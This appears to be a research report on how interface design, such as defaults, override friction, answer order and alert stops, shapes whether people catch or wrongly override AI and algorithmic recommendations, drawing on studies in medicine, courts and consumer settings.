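|---|---|---|---|
| **Sites with the 10-tablet default** | 38.3% | 54.1% | +15.8 points |
| **Sites with existing settings** | 28.4% | 36.0% | +7.6 points |

About half of the increase at the sites with the new default would probably have happened anyway. After adjusting for differences between sites, prescribers and patients, Bachhuber and colleagues estimated the default's effect at 7.6 points. That effect did not fade over the following year. But 46% of prescriptions at those sites were still for more than 10 tablets, so many prescribers were willing to change the number.

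Removing a default can also change behavior. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (2026) reports that prescriptions for one opioid were 15% smaller on average after a hospital removed a default of 20 tablets and made prescribers enter a number. Surgical residents showed no significant reduction, perhaps because 20 tablets had become their habit or suited their patients. Two earlier studies of removing defaults, which Bachhuber and colleagues cite, had mixed results.

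A much larger change followed when a hospital in Bristol removed a starch-based intravenous fluid from a prescribing template, though doctors could still order it elsewhere in the system. Herbert, Bordeaux and colleagues (2013) report in *Use of defaults on an electronic prescribing tool* that average use fell from 480 ml to 21 ml per patient. The study had no comparison hospital, and the clinicians already intended to use less starch, so the new template may have helped them do so.

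Interviews suggest that endorsement matters to professionals too. In *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions*, many participants described default doses as a sign of what was expected and appropriate. One trainee said of the hospital's record software, "We're very hardwired to believe Epic." In the study by Ancker and colleagues, an email had told all staff that the new default followed national guidance, so the effect at the medical practice could reflect the keystrokes needed to change the default, the guidance or both.

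A default that suits most patients can still be wrong for some. In England, safety guidance recommends prescribing ciclosporin, tacrolimus and diltiazem by brand name, partly because switching between versions of tacrolimus can raise the risk that a patient rejects a transplanted organ. *Impact of Electronic Health Record Interface Design on Unsafe Prescribing* (MacKenna, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) compared how often practices with different record systems broke this guidance. For these drugs, accepting a generic default is equivalent to missing an error. The opioid studies measured how many prescriptions moved towards the default, so they do not show how often a patient needed something else.

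### A pre-checked order that doctors rarely signed

Accepting a pre-filled answer doesn't always settle the decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors responded to an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. The rule-based software recommended a drug and a blood test and pre-ticked the boxes to order them. The alert appeared when the doctor opened the patient's record and was a hard stop, meaning the doctor had to respond before continuing.

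To override the alert, a doctor had to pick a reason from a list. Postponing it until the next visit required no reason. Accepting it put the ticked orders in a basket, where the doctor still had to sign them. Accepting could therefore take as many steps as overriding, or more, so this tested a pre-filled order with little override friction.

The alert appeared 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 60% of the time and postponed it 15% of the time. They placed about 350 blood tests in the basket but signed only a third of them, so about 9% of alerts led to a signed test from within the alert. For the two main types of blood pressure drug, they signed 33% and 39% of the orders they placed for new prescriptions, but only 12% and 14% of the orders to change an existing dose.

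Samal and colleagues infer that doctors accepted the recommendation and then changed their minds. Some may instead have clicked "accept" to get past the alert, never intending to sign. One doctor used the comment box to ask for the removal of an alert "that stops me from starting a visit". The study had no version with empty boxes, so it cannot show how many orders doctors placed because the boxes were already ticked.

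The alert still seems to have influenced treatment. In the trial that supplied these data, doctors who saw it signed orders in line with its advice more often than doctors who did not (50% vs. 35%), and many of those orders were placed outside the alert. Counting "accept" clicks would have overestimated how many orders were signed through the alert, but counting only the orders signed there would have missed much of its influence.

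The second step did not catch every mistake. In four cases, a doctor appears to have signed a drug order in error and learned of it from the patient. One patient found losartan, a blood pressure drug, on their medication list and wrote that they had never taken it.

### Acting unless vetoed, or waiting for consent

The software did not send the roughly 240 unsigned blood tests because it required a signature. If it had sent every test in the basket unless a doctor cancelled it, those tests could have gone ahead too. Designers of aircraft and drone controls call a system that waits for approval "management by consent", and one that acts unless the operator stops it "management by exception". Both can show the same recommendation and buttons, and differ only in what happens when the operator does nothing.

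The housing office example shows how much this can matter. Of the earlier 1,000 recommendations, 200 were wrong. Suppose the officer has time to read only 700 before Friday. If she catches 62% of the 140 errors in those files, as she did without friction, she misses 53. The other 300 files contain 60 wrong recommendations and 240 correct ones.

| | Wrong recommendations that take effect | Correct recommendations left waiting |
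|---|---|---|
| **The system waits for consent** | 53 | 240 |
| **The system acts unless vetoed** | 113 | 0 |

If the AI acts unless the officer vetoes it, more than twice as many errors go uncorrected as when it waits for her consent, even though she is just as careful and an override takes just as many clicks. Waiting for consent avoids those errors but creates a backlog, which can also harm people who need an answer. Waiting protects them only if the officer eventually reads the files. If she clears the backlog by clicking "accept" 300 times, the 60 errors take effect anyway, and the log shows that she approved each one.

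Whether software should wait for consent or act unless someone vetoes it depends partly on how much harm a delay does and whether the action can be undone. An AI agent can usually wait for an answer before deleting a folder. A drone avoiding another aircraft may not be able to wait, but its operator then has only seconds to notice that the proposed route is wrong and veto it. Software can also combine the two approaches, for instance by asking for consent to deletions but going ahead with changes that the user can easily reverse.

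Some countries treat people as organ donors unless they object, while others require them to sign up. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite Johnson and Goldstein's finding that consent rates were mostly in the high nineties in countries where people had to object, and far lower where they had to sign up. That gap is much wider than the 11 points in the repeated online experiment, where everyone had to click "next" and so had at least seen the question. In a national register, people who have never thought about donation count as having accepted the default. Countries also differ in many other ways, so the law may not explain the whole gap.

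Recorded consent does not always lead to an organ donation. In *Does changing defaults save lives?*, Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020) conclude from experiments and comparisons between and within countries that presuming consent is associated with higher rates of consent, donation and transplantation, but is one factor among many.

An experiment comparing veto with consent in AI oversight would need to give reviewers more cases than they can comfortably handle. If reviewers look at every case, silence nearly always means agreement, and the two designs will produce similar results. The researchers would have to count both delayed decisions and missed errors, since requiring consent can reduce errors by leaving difficult cases unresolved.

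## Does it matter whether the AI or the person answers first?

The housing software could hide its recommendation until the officer has read the file and recorded her own decision, then show it and let her change her decision. In this report, "commit-first" means this arrangement, and "AI-first" means the usual one, in which she sees the "refuse" recommendation from the start. Both can use the same AI, evidence and buttons.

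Answering first can make it easier for a person to override the AI. By the time the AI's answer, "refuse", appears, the officer has opened the payslip, noticed the back payment and chosen "grant". She already has reasons to override the AI, so the effort of finding them no longer discourages her. Her answer may also be the default. If "grant" stands unless she changes it, overriding the AI takes no clicks and accepting its answer takes at least one, so override friction, counted in clicks, is negative.

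That becomes a drawback when the AI is right. Suppose the officer has overlooked a rule about savings, and "refuse" is correct. To accept it, she has to reopen a file she thought was finished and give up a decision she has just worked out. People are often reluctant to abandon something they have put effort into, which psychologists call the sunk cost effect. *The Devil's Advocate*, a Chinese University of Hong Kong business school summary of an experiment with 30 rehabilitation doctors, adds a social reason. When advice arrives after experts have formed their own judgement, they tend to compare the two, and a contradiction can feel like a threat to their standing, especially if they are senior. Commit-first could therefore lead people to miss fewer of the AI's errors but wrongly override it more often.

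### An experiment with veterinary radiologists

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two arrangements in an early study of experts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings each image showed. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers for each image, clicked a button to reveal the AI's, and could then revise their own.

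The AI gave each finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored at least 60% with a red triangle. The researchers counted a finding as actually present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the images earlier had reported it.

Every answer on the form defaulted to "no", so radiologists had to change an answer to agree with a flag but could leave it alone to disagree. Extra clicks therefore cannot explain why the AI-first group agreed with the flags more often.

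| | AI-first | Commit-first |
|---|---|---|
| **Final answers that matched the AI's** | 91% | 89% |
| **Flagged findings that radiologists reported** | 71% | 65% |
| **AI errors caught\*** | 62% | 66% |
| **Wrong overrides\*** | 4% | 6% |
| **Images on which radiologists found the AI useful** | 36% | 17% |

\* Only for findings on which experts rarely disagree, so that the correct answer is fairly reliable.

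Overall agreement was high in both groups because only 7% of the possible findings were present, and both the radiologists and the AI mostly answered "no". The flagged findings show the difference between the groups better. The gap in overall agreement was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the gap for flagged findings was significant only at the study's more lenient 10% level.

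Findings close to the 60% cut-off give the clearest evidence of anchoring. A score of 59% means almost the same as a score of 60%, but only the higher one produced a red triangle. The AI-first group reported 20% of the findings that scored just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it. The commit-first group reported 25% and 40%. The triangle influenced both groups, but it had more effect on people who had not yet given an answer. The groups differed mostly on less serious findings. For findings that needed immediate care, they accepted flags at nearly the same rate (67% and 65%), perhaps because the radiologists examined those findings more carefully themselves.

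The AI-first group followed the AI more often, so they made fewer wrong overrides but also caught fewer of its errors. The gap in errors caught is smaller than its margin of error, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the trade-off than for its size. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% for the AI-first group and 90% for the commit-first group. The AI alone scored 94%.

Radiologists who answered first rarely changed their answers. They revised 70 of 10,560, equivalent to about 5% of the cases in which they had initially disagreed with the AI. In 47 of those revisions, they added a finding that the AI had flagged. They often spent little time looking at the AI's answers, so for much of the task their results were close to those of people working alone.

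The extra step made no clear difference to speed, although Fogliato and colleagues expected it to slow people down. The groups' median times per image were 152 and 139 seconds, and their averages were 189 and 191. Individual speeds varied from about one minute per image to more than six, so a study of 19 people could easily have missed a modest delay. The commit-first group nevertheless rated the AI's help with their speed lower, at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the AI-first group.

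The arrangement also changed how radiologists reacted to disagreeing with the AI. When AI-first radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they said they would ask a colleague for a second opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for the commit-first group. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. These averages are rough because some participants never asked for a second opinion. They suggest that committing first makes people more confident when they disagree with the AI, which helps only if they are right.

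### When a first answer does not last

Earlier experiments with lay people found more benefit in having the person answer first. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to estimate how likely defendants were to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Those who gave an estimate before seeing the algorithm's were the most accurate, although Fogliato and colleagues describe the gain as marginal. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI was wrong, people who had answered first followed it less and performed better, but still sometimes followed it.

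In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found that the benefit could disappear as soon as the AI's answer arrived. They asked 150 people in Spain to rate the guilt of three defendants as high, medium or low, based on witness statements that pointed clearly one way. In the third case, a supposed AI gave the opposite verdict. Of the people who judged this case before seeing the AI's answer, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards.

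The commit-first group then saw the wrong verdict and had to confirm or modify it. Their accuracy fell to 43%, not significantly different from the AI-first group's 34% at the same step. Of the 74 people who had committed first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 gave the right answer and the other 32 chose "medium". The result was similar in a larger experiment with 260 people and nine cases, where about 30% of each group correctly handled all three cases in which the AI was wrong.

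Part of the explanation may be how people entered their final answers. The veterinary radiologists' own answers stayed in place unless they changed them. In the guilt experiment, the last screen asked people to confirm or modify the AI's verdict. Confirming took one click, but people who wanted to keep a different answer had to open a list and choose it again. Committing first had given them a judgement to defend, but the AI's answer was now the default. The two studies also differed in task and in participants' expertise, so this is a guess. A direct test would give everyone the same cases and vary only whose answer carries over to the last screen.

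### When the AI copies the person

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, they suggested three diagnoses, gave evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Twenty-seven physicians could use the AI from the start. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as medical databases, then consulted the AI and could revise their answers.

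Physicians averaged 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first. The second group's initial answers, written without AI, averaged 75%, and the AI alone averaged 87%. Both orders therefore helped, and the difference of three percentage points between them could be due to chance. The trial was designed to detect a difference of ten.

AI-first physicians scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that would most affect a patient. The difference was 8.9 points, with a plausible range of about 1 to 16. They also took less time per case, 631 seconds compared with 688 for commit-first physicians, but that difference was not significant. It became significant when the researchers excluded six commit-first physicians who had not followed the instructions, which raised the commit-first time to 723 seconds.

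These physicians were much more willing to revise than the radiologists, so people who commit to an answer first do not necessarily stick to it. The physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. The system may have encouraged revision by showing where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, commenting on each diagnosis, and answering questions. The AI also outperformed the physicians by more than the radiologists' AI outperformed the radiologists, so the physicians had more to gain from its advice.

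The trial also suggested that seeing physicians' answers influenced the AI's own analysis. Commit-first physicians pasted the case and their answers into the system together, and the AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. To check whether it had, Everett and colleagues compared 29 of its analyses from each group, matched by case, with physicians' initial answers. The AI's list included all three of the physicians' diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received their answers and in 3% when it had not. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% and 24% of cases, respectively.

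The AI listed five diagnoses, so it could repeat all three of the physician's and still add two of its own. But the overlap shows that its analysis was often not independent. Suppose the housing officer overlooks the note about back payment and enters "refuse". An AI that would have recommended "grant" from the file alone might now recommend "refuse" because she did. Review depends on disagreement to draw attention to possible mistakes, but she would see two matching answers and feel more confident, even though the AI's answer had added no information.

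Telling the AI to ignore the person's answer was not enough to stop it from copying that answer. A safer design would run the AI on the file alone, store its answer and reveal it only after the officer has committed to their own. The radiologists' AI analysed only the X-ray, so it had no answer to copy. The physicians took part between December 2024 and January 2025, and newer models may copy more or less often.

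Copying also makes it harder to tell from the trial how much the order itself matters. The commit-first physicians may have received a less useful second opinion, which could account for some of the 8.9-point gap. Everett and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory, and the trial involved no real patients.

### Reading the evidence first

A milder change is to show the evidence before the AI's answer without asking the reviewer to record a decision in between. The housing software could put the payslip at the top of the screen and the AI's "refuse" at the bottom. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar change with 278 people choosing products for a friend. Participants saw an AI summary of Amazon reviews either before or after they read four of the reviews, and rated the product on a five-point scale at each stage.

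The AI summary moved people's opinion of the product by an average of about 0.9 points in the direction it favoured when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had much the same influence in either position, so people who saw the summary first could still change their minds when they read the evidence, but an officer who accepts a recommendation without opening the file doesn't have that opportunity.

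Participants often failed to notice the summary's influence. In about 28% of judgements, the summary had influenced them more than the reviews had, but they ranked the reviews as more helpful. They made the opposite mistake in about 5%. An organisation therefore cannot rely on asking its reviewers whether the AI swayed them. The experiment is weaker evidence about accuracy, because an opinion of a product has no correct answer. The researchers had also rewritten the summaries to be wholly positive or negative, whereas Amazon's own summaries tend to be more measured.

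Experts can also abandon a correct judgement when they see an AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 repeated assessments (7%), participants went from a correct answer to an incorrect one when shown a wrong AI estimate. In 29, they went from an incorrect answer to a correct one when shown a correct AI estimate.

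On average, the pathologists' estimates were still closer to the truth with the AI than without it. Some of the changes probably had nothing to do with the AI, because estimates of this kind vary, and no group repeated the task without help for comparison. The study also didn't compare the two orders, because everyone saw the AI's estimate from the start in the second round. It does suggest that time pressure strengthens anchoring. In a statistical model of the final estimates, a pathologist's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's had 0.41. With a ten-second countdown, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. These figures are closely related to weight of advice, a common measure of how far people move towards a recommendation.

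### Letting someone else settle the disagreement

With commit-first, people still have to judge advice that contradicts them, and they are not very good at it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. They estimated that people who disagreed with a correct AI switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while people who were right when the AI was wrong kept their own answer 80% of the time.

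The AI was right in most of the disagreements, so people made more errors by rejecting its correct advice than by accepting its wrong advice. In every 100 cases, people were wrong and the AI was right in about 21, and they rejected the correct advice in about 14 of these. They were right and the AI was wrong in about 13, and they gave up their correct answer in only about 3 of these.

Berger and colleagues propose keeping the person's and the AI's answers separate. If they match, the decision stands. If they differ, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In the housing office, the officer would record "grant", the AI would separately produce "refuse", and a colleague would decide the case afresh. The officer would not have to override the AI, so she would see no explanation box and would not need to defend her answer.

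On the ten datasets, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average than giving people AI advice. This result comes from combining answers that people had already given in other studies, so it does not show how colleagues would behave if they knew they were breaking a tie. The method also needs a second person in roughly 20% to 50% of cases.

Tiebreaking was more accurate overall, but it missed more of the AI's errors. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time, far more often than people who received its advice directly. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people defending their own answer. People tend to find the same cases difficult, and the tiebreaker has no earlier judgement to protect. Across all cases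 where the AI was wrong, tiebreaking was about 12 percentage points less accurate than ordinary advice.

### When committing first helps

Commit-first makes people agree less with the AI, whether it is right or wrong. Whether that improves decisions depends first on how often the AI fails. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, g the increase in the share of errors caught, and l the increase in the share of correct recommendations that people wrongly override. Committing first improves joint accuracy when

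e × g > (1 − e) × l

In the radiologists' results, g was 4 percentage points and l was 2. With those values, commit-first produces more correct decisions only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. The values are uncertain, but they show why commit-first can lower accuracy when the AI is usually right, even if it helps people catch errors.

The answer can change if missed errors do more harm than wrong overrides. Suppose the same values applied to the housing office's 1,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong. Committing first would catch 8 more errors but add 16 wrong overrides, so the office would make 8 more mistakes in total. But if a missed error is five times as bad as a wrong override, catching those 8 errors prevents as much harm as avoiding 40 wrong overrides. Committing first would then be worthwhile whenever the AI was wrong more than about 9% of the time.

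The reviewer also needs to be good enough at the task for a first answer to be worth defending. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues used, people identifying fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own, which is close to chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. They would usually do better to take the AI's advice than to defend a guess. An experienced housing officer is in a stronger position, provided she has time to read the file. If she had forty files to finish in a day, she could enter anything in the first box just to reveal the AI's answer, and the log would still record it as an independent judgement.

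## When does making an override harder help, and when does it harm?

Hospitals sometimes make overriding harder on purpose. When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing software checks the order against the patient's record and may display a warning, for example that the drug interacts with another one the patient takes. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, distinguish two main designs for these warnings. A soft stop usually requires the doctor only to acknowledge the warning. A hard stop blocks the order, although some hard stops let it through after a substantial extra step, such as a call to a pharmacist.

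How often doctors dismiss these warnings is a poor guide to how often people would override an AI. Many of the warnings come from fixed rules, so doctors learn which ones they can safely ignore, whereas the mistakes of an AI that is usually right are harder to predict. The doctor has also chosen a drug before the warning appears, much as in commit-first review, and overrides the warning by keeping that choice, while the housing officer has to replace the AI's decision with her own. The studies are more useful for showing how people react when an override takes extra work, and what goes wrong when a justified override doesn't go through in time.

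### How often doctors dismiss warnings

*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier review that found prescribers overrode or ignored 49% to 96% of warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same range, 46% to 96%, across 23 studies.

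Many of the warnings did not deserve to be followed, so such high override rates don't necessarily show carelessness. Pharmacists, doctors and other reviewers used patients' records to judge whether each override was appropriate. The average share they approved ranged from 29% in one study to 100% in another, and it varied with the type of warning.

| Type of warning | Share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate |
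|---|---|
| Allergy | 63–100% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 27–88% |
| Risks for older patients | 14–57% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0–95% |

The share of drug-interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across studies, which is too wide to reflect only differences between doctors. Each study used its own criteria for an appropriate override. Reviewers within a study usually agreed, but they were applying the same criteria, so their agreement doesn't show that the criteria were right.

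These figures also cover only the warnings that doctors overrode. They show how many overrides were inappropriate, but not how often a doctor abandoned a good prescription because of a bad warning (a missed error). A hospital thinking of making overrides harder needs both figures, because the extra work is likely to reduce inappropriate overrides but increase missed errors. Inappropriate overrides are a serious problem. Five of the 23 studies examined harm from drugs, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more of it.

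How much work it takes to accept a warning also matters. Bell and colleagues watched prescribers on three cardiac wards of a London hospital, who overrode 77 of 119 warnings. (The abstract gives 69% of 199, which doesn't match the study's tables.) One warning prompted prescribers to assess the patient's risk of blood clots. To override it, they had to click a button and give a reason. They overrode it 14 times out of 15 during ward rounds, but only 6 times out of 19 at other times.

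The override took the same steps in both situations, but accepting the warning meant completing the assessment, and junior doctors had no time for that before the round moved on. Overriding with a reason was quicker, so override friction was probably negative during rounds. A hospital that wanted fewer overrides of this warning could move it to the afternoon, when staff normally did the assessments, without changing the override button.

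### A near hard stop for a dangerous combination

Taking warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can cause bleeding. In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a much stronger warning against the combination. The warning blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, described it as a "nearly hard stop".

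The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to either this warning or the hospitals' existing arrangement, which relied on a pharmacist. The software generated 342 alerts. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, which happened after 57.2% of alerts in the near-hard-stop group and 13.5% in the other group.

After six months, the university's ethics board stopped the trial because the near hard stop had delayed treatment for four patients, though none came to harm. Some had waited for an antibiotic they needed, and in other cases the clinician had stopped the warfarin by accident (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*). The board had at first refused to approve the trial because it considered the new warning so obviously effective that leaving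 the control group without it would be unethical.

The four patients amount to at least one for every 85 alerts in the near-hard-stop group, since only some of the 342 alerts appeared in that group. The trial's main measure would not have revealed the problem, because it counted giving up on a drug the patient needed as a "desired response", the same as avoiding a dangerous combination. About 300 patients a year at the university's hospitals received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. The trial therefore shows that a large increase in friction can change what doctors do, but it does not show how many of the changed decisions were better.

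Pharmacists at the hospitals continued to call doctors about the combination. A call also takes time, but unlike a form, a pharmacist can tell a justified order from a mistake. The ten-minute measure may have understated the effect of the calls if some doctors changed the prescription later.

Most research on prescribing warnings also leaves out what happened to patients. Of the 69 studies in the 2025 review, 58 found that warnings improved prescribing, but only 11 reported patient outcomes, and 7 of those found a benefit. Randomised trials found better prescribing less often (8 of 13) than the other studies did (50 of 56). Few of the studies met the reviewers' standards for quality.

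### Having to write down a reason

A trial by Meeker and colleagues, published in 2016, tested a requirement much closer to the housing officer's explanation box. It studied how 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles treated respiratory infections for which antibiotics are inappropriate. Some clinicians had to write a justification whenever they prescribed an antibiotic for one of these infections. Others received a monthly email comparing their prescribing with that of the best performers, or saw suggestions for other treatments. Some practices had more than one of these measures, and a control group had none.

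The measures ended after 18 months, and the researchers followed the clinicians for another year. *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, gives the share of visits that led to an inappropriate prescription.

| | When the measures ended | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| **Written justification** | 6.1% | 10.2% |
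| **Monthly comparison** | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| **Suggested alternatives** | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| **Control group** | 14.2% | 11.8% |

During the trial, inappropriate prescribing fell significantly more among clinicians who had to write a justification than in the control group. The effect faded soon after the practices removed the requirement. The gap between the two groups shrank from 8.1 percentage points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. This suggests the requirement had made prescribing more trouble without changing many clinicians' minds about antibiotics. The effect of the monthly emails, which added no work to any individual prescription, lasted longer. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have come to see careful prescribing as part of their professional identity.

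Written justifications were unusually likely to help in this trial because the trial counted only visits at which an antibiotic was inappropriate, so nearly every prescription that the requirement deterred would have been a mistake. In the typing experiment by Beck and colleagues, where the AI was wrong in more than half of the cases, deterring people from disagreeing also left many errors uncorrected.

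A required reason can also interrupt work that has nothing to do with the warning. At the London hospital, the blood clot warning appeared for every drug a doctor prescribed until someone completed the assessment or overrode it. Staff told Bell and colleagues that the interruptions broke their concentration and delayed urgent drugs. One doctor who prescribed several drugs in a row forgot to press the override button for one of them, so the software did not place that order. The doctor found out when a colleague asked why the patient had no potassium.

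Some warnings may need to be hard to dismiss. Bell and colleagues cite a study in which prescribers whose warnings required no action were 3.6 times as likely to make a prescribing error as those whose warnings required action. They also cite the argument that giving a reason for an override makes doctors reconsider a risky order. Whether reconsidering improves the decision depends on how good the original decision was.

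### How good are people's overrides?

Courts provide some of the best evidence, because judges often see an algorithm's recommendation and then make their own decision. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large American city from 2016 to early 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. By law, the judges could consider only those risks.

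A judge might override the algorithm because she thinks it has misjudged a defendant, or because she wants to release more people in general. To separate these reasons, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested. Any difference in misconduct then comes from how well each picks out risky defendants.

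Comparing a judge with an algorithm is hard because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and an algorithm would also release 80, including 70 of the same people. Of those 70, 12 later miss court or are arrested, as do 4 of the 10 whom only the judge released. The judge's misconduct rate is 16 out of 80, or 20%.

The algorithm's rate depends on the 10 people it would have released but the judge detained. The rate is 15% (12 out of 80) if none of them would have caused trouble, and 27.5% (22 out of 80) if all of them would have. The judge's own records therefore can't show whether she did better or worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues applied these two extreme assumptions to the real data and found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

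The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, which let the researchers narrow this range. Lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants, and the lenient ones released many people whom the strict ones would have detained. The researchers measured how misconduct among defendants with low risk scores changed from stricter judges to more lenient ones, then extended the trend to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone below a given score. The estimate depends on the trend continuing, but other ways of extending it gave similar results.

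On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

This is a weaker argument for making overrides harder than it first appears, because the better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A form that discouraged every judge equally would have blocked the good overrides along with the bad, and a manager could not have told the two groups of judges apart by their override rates.

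The judges differed more in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became stricter with low-risk defendants after another defendant whose case they had handled was arrested for a serious violent offence.

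Greater public pressure did not improve the judges' decisions. In a second paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before a competitive election. Misconduct rates barely changed, and the judges soon went back to their usual behaviour. The most likely explanation is that an election makes it riskier for judges to release someone against the algorithm's advice, which gives them a reason to override less often but no new information about the defendant.

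Evidence from other fields also casts doubt on the average override. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), cited by Angelova and colleagues, found that managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees. Selection is a problem here too, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. A manager with few good applicants might also override more and hire worse people even if each override was sensible. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification.

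However, departing from a rule isn't always a sign of poor judgement. Finkelstein and colleagues found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they knew more about when the guidelines did not apply.

### Which choice to slow down

A designer who wants people to think harder can add a step to overriding the AI, to accepting its answer, or to both. These choices have different effects, even if the added step takes the same time.

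| Extra work | Example from the housing office | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Only to override** | The officer has to explain why she rejects a refusal | Fewer wrong overrides, but more missed errors |
| **Only to accept** | She has to enter the applicant's income before accepting a refusal | Fewer missed errors, but more wrong overrides |
| **For both** | She has to enter the income before either button works | No change in override friction, but possibly better decisions if the step makes her read the payslip |

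Adding work only to overrides usually takes the least staff time, because people override less often than they accept. In the earlier example without friction, the officer overrode 160 of 1,000 recommendations. If each explanation takes one minute, explaining the overrides takes 2 hours and 40 minutes, explaining the acceptances takes 14 hours, and explaining every decision takes almost 17. An office could easily require explanations only for overrides because that saves time, and then describe the requirement as a safety measure.

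Researchers who recommend deliberate friction for AI mostly mean the other two options. In *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, La Rosa and Beretta describe systems that make people wait for the AI's answer, give it only on request, or present opposing answers from several AIs. They warn that too much friction can frustrate people, that people can get used to it and stop paying attention, and that delays may do harm in urgent work.

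Tesla's Autosteer, for example, requires work from drivers even when they accept the AI's steering. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* notes that drivers have to hold the steering wheel while the car steers itself. This requirement is meant to keep them attentive, and it should also make overriding quicker because their hands are already on the wheel.

Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, tested whether an extra click would make people rely less on an AI. They gave 100 people multiple-choice questions on foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology, with a button to see the AI's answer. For 53 of them, pressing it sometimes brought up a second button and a message asking whether they really wanted to see the answer. The message also compared their score on a warm-up quiz with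 the AI's. This happened only in subjects where they had beaten the AI.

The group with the second button looked at the AI's answers significantly less often in all four subjects, but their accuracy did not differ significantly from the other group's. The largest difference in accuracy was in foreign policy, where they got 46% right and the other group got 40%. The AI was right only about 30% of the time in that subject, partly because the researchers had deliberately made it worse.

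The extra click was probably not the main reason people asked for the AI's answers less often. People in that group also asked for fewer of its answers in biology, where nobody saw the second button. The AI was right about 90% of the time in biology, and no participant beat it in the quiz. But in other subjects, the group had read a message that the AI scored poorly, and they also gave it a lower rating in biology. Several participants mentioned the message when they explained why they had not clicked. To isolate the effect of the click, the researchers would need one group that saw the second button without the message and another that saw the message without the button.

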